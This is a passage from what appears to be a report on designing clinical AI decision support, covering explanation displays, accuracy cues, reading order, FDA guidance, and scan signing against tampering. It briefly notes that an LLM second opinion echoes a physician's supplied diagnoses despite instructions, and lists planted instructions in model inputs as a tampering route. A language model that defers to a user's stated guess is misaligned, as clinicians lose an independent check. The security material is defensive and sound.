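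Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. The 4.4% gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it can't be credited to the explanations alone. Explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased models, even though they openly pointed to the irrelevant features, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

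These explanations were image-based and shown in written cases, and clearer ones might work better. But the test was easy in one respect, because the explanation contained a visible clue that the model was wrong, and many errors would give no such clue.

In another experiment, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans three times, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap. The increase from the second reading to the third was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven of 875 readings if every neurosurgeon read every scan, and a third look might have produced it without a heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were wrong.

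Several other studies in the review point the same way:

| Participants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92 radiologists, 2,760 decisions | Heatmaps, alone or with numerical attributes | No reduction in over-reliance on wrong suggestions |
| 28 clinicians, breast cancer | Increasingly detailed explanations | Lower accuracy and understanding with more detail; no effect on trust |
| 45 emergency physicians, real patients | Predictions with heatmaps on chest X-rays | No change in diagnoses |
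| 10 clinicians | Several formats, including SHAP | 86% compliance with the AI's predictions, even on misclassified cases that the researchers had deliberately included |

The experiment with 92 radiologists is the largest of these, but its explanations were designed by hand, so Ud Din and colleagues discuss it outside their main results. They found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one neutral. Six studies are too few to settle the question, especially as the median study in this field included only 10 clinicians.

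Some studies show a benefit from explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice they saw was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will look helpful when the advice is always correct, but could do harm when it is wrong. Haas and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate overall than those who didn't, but overruled the model's errors less often.

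### Why clinicians like them anyway

Clinicians usually say they want explanations. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, who mostly preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to take in. They also valued counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the prediction to change, but considered short if-then rules too superficial. In the imaging review, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it.

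More trust in a result is an improvement only if the result is reliable. Clinicians also can't always tell whether they have understood an explanation. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often overrated how well they understood them. A supplier's satisfaction survey is therefore not evidence that its product is safe.

There are still good reasons to show explanations. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study found them useful for complex or unfamiliar cases and when getting to know a tool. A developer who examines thousands of heatmaps may also discover that a model relies on bone density, which a doctor looking at one patient's heatmap could hardly notice.

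Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives look more promising. In one study, 10 clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI when they saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In another, the accuracy of 16 clinicians rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. Both studies were small, and comparing cases takes time that a stroke team may not have. For a stroke alert, a plain box around the suspected blockage is probably enough, since it is meant to show the doctor where to look.

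### Links to the source

Doctors can check an LLM's summary only against its source material. The screen can name the source document, link to the exact passage, or show the passage beside the claim. Showing the passage takes the most space but needs no click, which matters if a busy doctor has 20 statements to check.

FDA's guidance for developers and agency staff, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends identifying the sources behind a recommendation, including the date or version of any practice guideline, and making them available to the user. In one of its examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of studies fails the agency's test, partly because users can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

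A link shows where a statement came from, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. If the record is wrong, the link leads to the same mistake. A model may also cite a real letter for a claim that the letter doesn't support, and readers may take the link as proof that somebody has checked the claim.

Links to the source can't show what the model left out, because an omission has no sentence to link from. The screen can partly make up for this by listing the documents the model processed and those it couldn't open. Hospitals could also print the source passage beside only the statements that could do the most harm if wrong, such as those about allergies, doses and blood thinners, and use ordinary links for the rest.

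### Missing and unusual input

When an input is missing, software can withhold the result, give it with a warning, or fill the gap with a typical value. The last option is dangerous if the screen doesn't show that the value was filled in. A sepsis score that substitutes a normal value for a missing blood test will tend to look reassuring for patients who haven't had the test yet.

The FDA recommends telling users about missing, corrupted or unexpected data along with the result. In one of its examples, software uses age and daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, and also reports how many days have no step data and whether the counts vary widely.

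Unusual input is harder to recognize because nothing is missing. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers. When researchers trained models on scans from one manufacturer or protocol and tested them on another, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random diseased patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so the models misranked about five more pairs in every 100. Software can usually read the scanner's make from the image file and warn the user if the model's training data included no scans from that make.

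These warnings can be too frequent or too vague to be useful. A hospital that receives scans from 15 others might see "unfamiliar scanner" on half of them, and that warning doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Withholding the result is better when an essential input is missing. For lesser problems, the warning should include the consequence, as in "patient moved; small blockages may not show".

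### Accuracy cues

Another option is to show how likely the advice is to be right. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2026 trial, reported in a preprint, with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

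The ratings came from three LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters was the model that had given the advice. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above the benchmark but below 100%, and green if it was exactly 100%.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, and better than anything in the research on heatmaps, but the interval is wide, and a benefit at its lower end would be very small.

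The trial can't show which cue worked, because the same group received both. A trial with four groups, given the benchmark figure, the light, both or neither, would separate their effects. The 7.6-point difference is also an average across all six cases, so it could reflect better rejection of wrong advice, better use of right advice, or some of each. And the physicians may have reasoned more carefully when the light was red, or simply moved their trust from ChatGPT to the light. The score would look the same either way, but relying on the light would be dangerous whenever it was wrong.

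The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that the researchers had altered, so it had a fair chance of detecting that they differed from what it would have recommended. A model is more likely to agree with a mistake it made itself. The other two models offer some protection, but models can share errors, especially if they all read the same faulty record. In the dental test, a false hint lowered the accuracy of all five models.

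If three models each missed an error 10% of the time, independently, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases, but if they always missed the same errors, that would rise to once in 10. Averaging can also hide disagreement. With a benchmark of 85%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average 87% and turn the light orange, even though one rating was far below the benchmark.

The table assumes that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. At those rates, a larger share of red lights would be false alarms in a hospital where wrong advice is rare.

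| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong, as in the trial | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, red light | 400 | 40 |
| Right, red light | 100 | 190 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 80% | 17% |
| Wrong, no red light | 100 | 10 |
| Share of the rest that are wrong | 20% | 1.3% |

If 5% of recommendations were wrong, five out of six red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. If the raters shared many of the adviser's errors, and the light turned red for only 30% of wrong recommendations, advice without a red light would be wrong 4.4% of the time, hardly better than the 5% with no light. A physician who relaxed on seeing green or orange could easily do worse with the light than without it.

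A hospital that wants such a light should use local cases to measure how often it turns red when the adviser is wrong. Raters from different developers seem preferable, and the adviser shouldn't rate itself. Until there are results from real practice, it might be safest to show only the red light and leave everything else unmarked, though this trial didn't test that version.

### What the FDA recommends showing

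US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA's January 2026 guidance recommends four things to meet it:

1. State the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients.
2. Identify the input the software needs, in plain language, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have.
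3. Describe how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients.
4. Show relevant information about the individual patient with the result, along with what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected data.

The first three can go in the labeling, but the fourth belongs in the output. FDA also warns against information overload and advises starting with the details that matter most for the decision. The recommendations aren't binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. Hospitals can still use the list when they buy software, including products that don't qualify for the exemption.

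FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, since the user can't properly consider other information. Its examples include software that searches patient data for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm, and software that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient. These tools remain medical devices under FDA oversight, but that doesn't mean they are unsafe or that hospitals shouldn't use them. Software that analyzes the scan itself fails the first criterion, whether or not the decision is urgent.

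A neurologist who gets a stroke alert may well have time to check the result for that patient by opening the scan and looking at the marked artery. Finding out how the developers validated the program, and on which patients, takes much longer and has to happen before the hospital starts using it.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance's examples help a little. FDA still oversees a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but it doesn't intend to enforce device rules for one that estimates mortality 90 days and a year after a lung transplant.

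The FDA guidance also expects clinicians to see the main variables behind a recommendation, but trials of explanations give little reason to think that this alone will help them reject errors. Most of the guidance's list covers other information, such as inputs, gaps and validation, which clinicians can compare with the patient. That seems a sounder basis for review than a heatmap, although the FDA draws on its experience evaluating software rather than on trials of these displays.

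### A stroke alert before and after redesign

The phone app below is invented, but its faults come from the stroke programs and misreadings described earlier. The local figure is also invented, and a hospital would have to replace it with its own.

| Part of the screen | Before | After | Misreading it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for a flagged scan | "LVO detected" | "Possible blockage, right M1. Open the scan now" | The flag is a diagnosis |
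| Score | "95" | "High: 8 in 10 patients in this band had a blockage here last year" | There is a 95% chance of a blockage |
| Vessel density | "42%" | "Right side has 42% of the density of the left. Lower means a blockage is more likely" | A low number is reassuring |
| Image | Heatmap on a small preview | Box marked "look here", with a button that opens the full images | The colors outline a clot |
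| Side of the brain | Not shown | "Side entered by user: right" | The software found the side independently |
| Scan with no flag | Blank | "Analyzed 02:14. Nothing suspected in the carotid or M1. Other arteries not checked. Radiologist's reading still to come" | No large artery is blocked |
| Failed analysis | Blank | "NOT ANALYZED: images did not arrive. Read without software", with a notification | The software found nothing |

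The screen never shows all of this at once, because a flagged scan uses only the first five rows and the other two states need only a few lines each. If the flagged version is still too crowded for a phone, designers can remove the density first and then the score, but they have to keep the heading and the button. Neither the density nor the score should change the next step, which is to open the scan.

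The display omits a factor list and a traffic light because the doctor has only minutes, the full images are one tap away, and neither addition has been shown to help with this decision. Typical users should try the new wording before it goes live, since its writer may not notice what would confuse someone reading it at two in the morning.

A false flag will look as convincing on the new screen as on the old one. The redesign sends the doctor to the scan sooner, but whether they judge it independently depends partly on what they saw before opening it.

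## Arranging the work so that errors are caught

A doctor who has seen the software's flag on a scan can't read the scan as if the flag weren't there. The order in which clinicians and software work therefore affects which errors they catch, and a hospital can often change that order without the supplier's help. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Steps | What it catches best | Staff time | Where it fits |
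|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The software gives its result; the clinician reads the case with the result in view and decides | Findings the clinician would have overlooked | Usually the least per case | Emergencies such as stroke, if a full reading follows |
| Clinician commits first | The clinician records a judgment, sees the AI result, then keeps or changes the judgment | Wrong AI results | Between nothing and a minute and a half more per case in two trials | Diagnoses that can wait a few minutes; trainees |
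| Independent readings | Clinician and software judge the case separately; a fixed rule settles disagreements | Errors that only one of them makes | Another reading for some or all disagreements | Important image readings, if another clinician is available |
| AI as second reader | The clinician finishes reading; the software marks what it suspects; the clinician looks again at the marks | Overlooked findings | A second look at each mark | Searches for small findings, such as fractures |
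| AI sorts the cases | The software scores every case; the highest scores get two readers and the rest get one | Misses among high-scoring cases | Less overall than two readers for everyone | Screening, where most people are healthy |

Manuals may use names such as "first reader" differently. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* uses it to mean that the radiologist reviews the candidates the AI has picked out. If the radiologist reviews only those candidates, nobody will catch what the AI missed.

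### Before or after the clinician's own judgment

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI results along with the image, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI results. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its results from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The gap was wider for less urgent findings (76% and 65%) and almost disappeared for critical ones (67% and 65%).

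Accuracy is easiest to judge on the findings that radiologists rarely dispute. On those, the group that saw the AI first was right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. The group that committed to an answer first was right 94% and 66% of the time. Committing first may have made the radiologists slightly less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If these small differences are real, seeing the AI first gives better accuracy as long as the AI is wrong on less than a third of findings. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

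The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Both they and the other group averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Human radiologists showed a similar reluctance in one of four experiments reported in *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025). Fourteen Italian radiologists classified knee MRI scans as normal or abnormal, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. On half of the scans, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and their accuracy rose only from 76% to 77% after they saw it. On the other half, they saw the AI's answer from the start, and their accuracy was 84%.

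The largest comparison involving LLM advice is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and either revised or kept their answers.

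| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The difference in score was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did score significantly higher, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for these decisions improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. These physicians were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists, perhaps because the system listed each disagreement and criticized both sides. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

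The trial also suggested that a physician's answers can sway an LLM's second opinion. The researchers told the model to analyze the case before considering those answers, which were already in its input. In a sample of cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model hadn't received the answers, its list matched a physician's in full only 3% of the time. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the software withhold the clinician's answer until the model has finished, since an instruction to ignore it may not work.

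Having clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI result therefore makes most sense where a wrong result would do serious harm and clinicians are good at the task unaided. It also leaves a record of what they would have decided alone, which a hospital needs to estimate how often the AI misleads them.

### Rules for disagreement

Independent readings help only if someone decides in advance what to do when they differ. The table is based on 1,000 hypothetical scans, 100 of them with a blockage. We assume that each reader, human or AI, has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and that their errors are unrelated.

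| Rule | Blockages found | False alarms | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 85 | 45 | 0 |
| Act if either reader reports a blockage | 98 | 88 | 0 |
| Act only if both do | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Another clinician settles disagreements | 94 | 7 | 111 |

Acting when either report finds a problem suits an urgent first step that takes little effort, such as opening a stroke scan. Waiting until both reports find it suits a risky treatment that can be delayed. A third opinion gives a better balance than either approach, but someone must be free to give it, so the rule should include a deadline and a default for when nobody answers. A failed analysis should count as a missing reading, not as agreement.

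Real errors are often related, as with the M2 blockages that two stroke programs both missed, so the benefit will usually be smaller than in the table. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the third-opinion rule using recorded answers. If the first clinician disagreed with the AI, the answer of a second, randomly chosen clinician became final. This rule was the most accurate in three of their four experiments (87% for knee MRI, 89% for spinal X-rays and 85% for endoscopy), though on the X-rays it was only slightly more accurate than committing first. The knee scans would have required about 132 human readings per 100 cases.

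The rule did badly on electrocardiograms (ECGs). Accuracy under the rule was 63%, below the AI's own 70%. Clinicians alone were right only 54% of the time, and if clinicians generally find a task that hard, sending a disagreement to a second clinician is little better than tossing a coin.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined double reading in which the second reader saw the first reader's marks, so the two readings were not independent. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either another radiologist or an AI had marked them. At a typical screening prevalence, starting with the AI would have led to 208 recalls per 1,000 women, compared with 168 after a human first reader. Sensitivity was lower when the AI read first (85.2%, compared with 90.7%). One of the researchers works for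 the AI's manufacturer.

The radiologists were nevertheless more skeptical of the AI than of human readers. Their odds of correcting an error were about twice as high when the AI had made it, although the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who or what had made the marks and 13.6% when they didn't, which is a good reason to label the source of every mark. But the radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

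### Letting AI decide who reads: the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial gave AI a larger part in screening. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists, then followed their outcomes. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

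Screening also finds cancers that might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate in the AI group doesn't by itself show that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. For the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

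| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AusDoc's headline overstates the trial's result. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work, which would mean roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two.

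This trial provides much stronger evidence than a reader study with a few dozen cases, but it tested the whole arrangement and can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking them. It also measured interval cancers rather than deaths. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support letting software clear patients without a radiologist. Dai and Singh describe the risk of relying on software alone in *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion*, using the example of screening for diabetic eye disease, where a patient whom the software wrongly clears may never reach a specialist.

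Staff can also change how the work is arranged without anyone planning it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who could see the AI's "normal" label in their worklist. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, so they read the more suspicious cases without AI support. A hospital should watch how staff work through the list, and hide the label if the readings are meant to be independent.

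### Forced checks

A forced check interrupts clinicians before they can accept or reject a result. The software may require a written reason, delay its answer, or ask for evidence against that answer. It may also require clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the result, which is the forced check with the best evidence from clinicians.

Evidence on the other arrangements comes mainly from lay participants. Fogliato and colleagues summarize experiments in which people had to request the AI's advice or wait for it to load. These steps reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but took more time. Results were mixed when lay participants had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In one experiment they relied less on wrong advice, in another their accuracy improved only marginally, and in a third there was no difference. Clinicians have training and habits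 that lay participants lack, so these effects may not carry over to a ward.

Checks can also annoy people. The veterinary radiologists who committed to their own reading before seeing the AI's found the AI less useful than the other group did. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which a safety check should encourage. *The Devil's Advocate*, on an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, warn that clinicians may stop using a tool they find burdensome.

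Optional checks are less irritating, but the clinicians who need them may not use them. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists used a risk prediction tool. Senior clinicians challenged its reasoning, while junior ones tended to use it to structure their own. Diagnostic accuracy was about the same with and without the tool.

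If the software asks for a reason only when a clinician rejects its advice, accepting is easier than rejecting. A check that delays each of 80 results a day by 15 seconds would add 20 minutes of waiting, and clinicians would probably spend it looking at something else. A prompt such as "name one finding that doesn't fit" at least gives them something to do, but it needs testing with clinicians. I would keep such prompts for the few decisions where a wrong result could cause serious harm.

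### Sorting tasks into four zones

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu divide the work between clinicians and AI into four zones. A hospital can build a simple grid of this kind by asking whether clinicians do a task well without AI and whether the AI does it well without clinicians.

| | AI does it well | AI does it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians do it well | Independent readings, with another clinician for disagreements | Clinicians alone, or AI only after they commit |
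| Clinicians do it badly | AI first, with a check for the most harmful errors | Another test or a specialist |

Two of the experiments by Cabitza and colleagues are a rough test of this grid. For knee MRI, clinicians were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%. If "well" means at least 75%, both do well, so under the grid they should read the scans independently. That arrangement was the most accurate, at 87%.

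For ECGs, the figures were 54% and 70%, so under the grid, clinicians should rely on neither. But clinicians who saw the AI result first reached 82%. The grid's recommendation depends heavily on the cutoff: lowering it to 65% would move the task to the "AI first" zone, which matches that result. The ECG arrangements used different groups of people, so the 82% may partly reflect a stronger group.

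The grid doesn't account for how well clinicians can tell good advice from bad. On the researchers' measure of this ability, the ECG readers scored 84% and the knee readers 27%. A task can also fall into two zones, as with stroke software that is good at M1 blockages and poor at M2. The grid is useful for choosing which arrangement to try first, but a hospital still has to test that arrangement on local cases.

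### Whether clinicians should have the last word

Most hospitals let the clinician overrule the AI as a safeguard. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, overruling it could make the combined system worse.

Suppose, as in the knee experiment, that the AI is right in 80% of cases and the radiologist in 76%, and that their errors are unrelated. They would disagree in about 34 of every 100 cases, with the AI right in 19 and the radiologist in 15. A radiologist who always overruled the AI would therefore correct 15 errors and introduce 19. In a yes-or-no task, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases they overrule.

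In three of the four experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's result were less accurate than the AI alone. The veterinary radiologists scored 90% to 91% with help from an AI that scored 94%.

One argument for letting clinicians override the AI is that average accuracy counts all errors equally. Clinicians may be worse on average but still catch an absurd result, the wrong patient or an altered scan, which the experiments did not test. They can also improve results even when the AI is better than they are. In the spinal X-ray experiment, clinicians who committed to an answer first reached 88%, compared with 78% for the AI alone. Another argument concerns responsibility, since the clinicians and patient actors in Lawton and colleagues' study agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The researchers use the term "liability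 sink" for a clinician who takes the blame for faults in a system that others designed.

The accuracy argument seems sound for narrow tasks where local tests show that the AI is better. Even then, it supports getting a second opinion more than banning clinicians from overruling the AI. A clinician could overrule it freely to add care, such as a further scan, but ask a colleague before dismissing a warning of serious disease. If there is no time to ask, the clinician at the bedside still has to decide.

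### Asking a language model neutrally

Clinicians can influence an LLM's answer by how they describe the case, before there is an answer to overrule. One precaution is to describe the case neutrally first and name the suspected diagnosis only afterward.

Geduk and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when a question named a wrong diagnosis, which supports the advice to leave out a doubtful guess. But they asked every version in a new session, so they didn't test asking a neutral question first and then adding the guess in the same conversation. The questions were also in Turkish, and no clinicians took part.

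The trial by Everett and colleagues is closer to clinical practice. Physicians in the AI-first group pasted in only the case, while the others included their own answers. The AI-first group made better decisions, which fits the advice, but those physicians also saw the model's analysis before forming their own, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the wording. A direct test would have all physicians record a diagnosis, randomly assign them to include it in their first question or leave it out, and compare their final decisions.

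Until somebody runs that test, neutral questioning is a reasonable precaution that costs one extra question:

1. Enter the findings, including any that don't fit the suspected diagnosis, and leave out the guess itself.
2. Save the model's first answer.
3. Name the suspected diagnosis and ask for the evidence for and against it.
4. If the model now agrees, check whether it points to a finding that it had overlooked. If it doesn't, the agreement adds little.

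A neutrally worded question can still be slanted by what the doctor includes or leaves out. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung may describe the chest pain in detail and forget to mention the fever.

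## Protecting results against tampering

Clear displays and a sensible order of work mostly help clinicians catch the AI system's own errors. If someone has altered the scan, letter or alert, even a careful clinician may have no unaltered version to compare it with. The hospital then depends on technical controls that prevent or reveal the change, and each control needs someone to run it.

| Entry point and control | What it stops | What it misses | Who must run it |
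|---|---|---|---|
| Image or record: few accounts with edit rights, signature at the scanner | Edits by people without rights; unnoticed changes to a signed scan | Anything false before signing; misuse of an authorized account | Hospital imaging IT, with the scanner's maker |
| Other text the model reads: limits on what it can read and do, a check of claims against the patient's findings | Actions the model has no permission for; many planted instructions and diagnoses | A changed finding, such as a false blood result | The supplier builds it; the hospital tests it |
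| Training data: source records, screening of answers against a separate knowledge source | Many false medical claims | Omissions; claims that are true in general but wrong for this patient | The supplier |
| Retrieval library: approved documents, a named editor | Documents from unknown sources | An approved guideline that is wrong or out of date | The hospital's pharmacy or guideline committee |
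| Instructions or rules: approval by two people, a version log, disclosure of funding | Secret changes by one person | Slanted changes that both people approve | The supplier and a senior clinician at the hospital |
| Transfer to the screen: encryption, signed results, confirmation of receipt | Altered results and dropped alerts | A result that was false when the software sent it | The supplier and the hospital's network team |

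### Limiting who can change a scan

Very few of the many staff who need to read scans also need to overwrite them. Giving each account only the rights its owner needs is standard advice in computer security, but medical imaging was slow to adopt it. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard format for medical images and also governs how machines exchange them. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) reports that DICOM gave workstations no way to pass a user's identity to the image archive until 2004.

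The archive should also be on a separate part of the network from office computers, and outsiders should not be able to reach it. Eichelberg and colleagues cite surveys from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of archives open to the internet, with the number rising. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a more recent measurement of exposed imaging services, warns that these services can give strangers access to patients' names and clinical notes. An assessor who finds an exposed server should also check whether it accepts files from outside, because an outsider who can replace a scan can affect the patient's treatment as well as their privacy.

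Encryption protects scans sent between machines. The DICOM standard has included it since 2000, and a hospital can add it to older scanners with a gateway, a small device that encrypts their traffic. Encryption would have blocked the interception of scans in the *CT-GAN* experiment, but it does not stop someone who logs in to the archive from editing scans there.

### Signing one scan and its result

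A digital signature reveals a change wherever it happened after signing. It uses two linked keys, a private one that stays secret inside the device and a public one that anybody may have. For a CT scan of a patient with a suspected stroke, the process could go like this:

1. The scanner computes a fingerprint of the scan, a short string of characters that depends on every pixel. Altering a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint.
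2. The scanner encrypts the fingerprint with its private key. The encrypted fingerprint is the signature. The scanner stores it in the file along with a certificate, which identifies the scanner and contains its public key.
3. The scanner sends the file to the archive, which passes it to the stroke software.
4. The software decrypts the signature with the public key, computes a new fingerprint from the file it received, and compares the two. It also checks that the certificate is one the hospital trusts.
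5. The software analyzes the scan and writes its result, "possible blockage, right M1". It adds the scan's fingerprint and signs the result with its own private key.
6. The doctor's viewer verifies both signatures and checks that the fingerprint in the result matches the scan on the screen.

The last two steps prevent somebody from attaching a genuine result to the wrong scan. DICOM (2026), the current edition of the standard's security rules, describes the signing method. The explanatory part of DICOM (2024) adds a variation in which the archive signs a list of every file in an examination, which makes it possible to detect a missing file, as a signature on a single file can't. Similarly, if the phone app has to confirm each alert, the server can warn somebody when no confirmation arrives.

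If a check fails, the doctor needs a message that can't be mistaken for an ordinary technical error. It could read "SCAN CHANGED since the scanner signed it. AI result withheld. Compare with the copy on the scanner, and call imaging IT". The viewer should still let the doctor open the scan, because a failed check doesn't prove an attack. For example, some compressed formats let software rearrange the pixel data without changing the picture, which can invalidate the signature. A scan with no signature needs a different message from one whose signature has failed.

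A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the device signed it, but not that the file was accurate when signed. If malicious software inside the scanner adds a tumor to the image before step 1, the scanner will sign the false image. Similarly, if the stroke software mistakes a bend for a blockage, the incorrect result will reach the phone with a valid signature.

The signature also covers only the parts of the file that the device signed. DICOM (2024) lists the minimum that a scanner's signature must cover, which includes the pixels and the equipment details but not the patient's name or number. This lets clerks correct a misspelled name, but somebody could also assign the scan to another patient without invalidating the signature. Manufacturers may include more than the minimum, so a hospital should ask which fields its scanners sign.

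### How far hospitals use signatures

DICOM introduced digital signatures in 2001, but they are optional. Almost two decades later, Eichelberg and colleagues found that very few scanners could apply them. By their account, hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their other devices can't use them, and manufacturers don't offer them because hospitals don't ask. Hospitals also need a system to issue, renew and withdraw the certificates for every device, and in 2020 there was no accepted standard for doing this in imaging. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* named the lack of such a system as an obstacle in 2007.

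There appears to be no recent count of hospitals that sign their scans, but the state of the DICOM standard suggests that few do. The 2026 edition still allows new signatures to use MD5 and SHA-1, two old fingerprinting methods for which researchers have produced different files with the same fingerprint. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a draft update from March 2026 by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, would add newer methods. According to the draft, most certificate issuers and software no longer support the type of certificate that DICOM requires.

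A hospital should assume that its scans are unsigned until a test shows otherwise. On a test system, staff can change one pixel of a supposedly signed scan and see whether the viewer warns them. If the scanners can't sign, a gateway can receive each scan and sign it before it goes to the archive, though this leaves scans unprotected on the cable between scanner and gateway.

If a hospital accepts both signed and unsigned scans, an attacker can delete the signature from an altered scan and nobody would notice. The viewing software should have a list of which scanners sign their scans, and treat an unsigned scan from one of them as having failed the signature check.

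Signatures also become harder to verify over time because their certificates usually expire after a few years, and a radiologist may want to compare a scan with one from ten years ago. A trusted outside service can add a timestamp to show that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, but timestamps need renewing too.

### Watermarks and synthetic-image detectors

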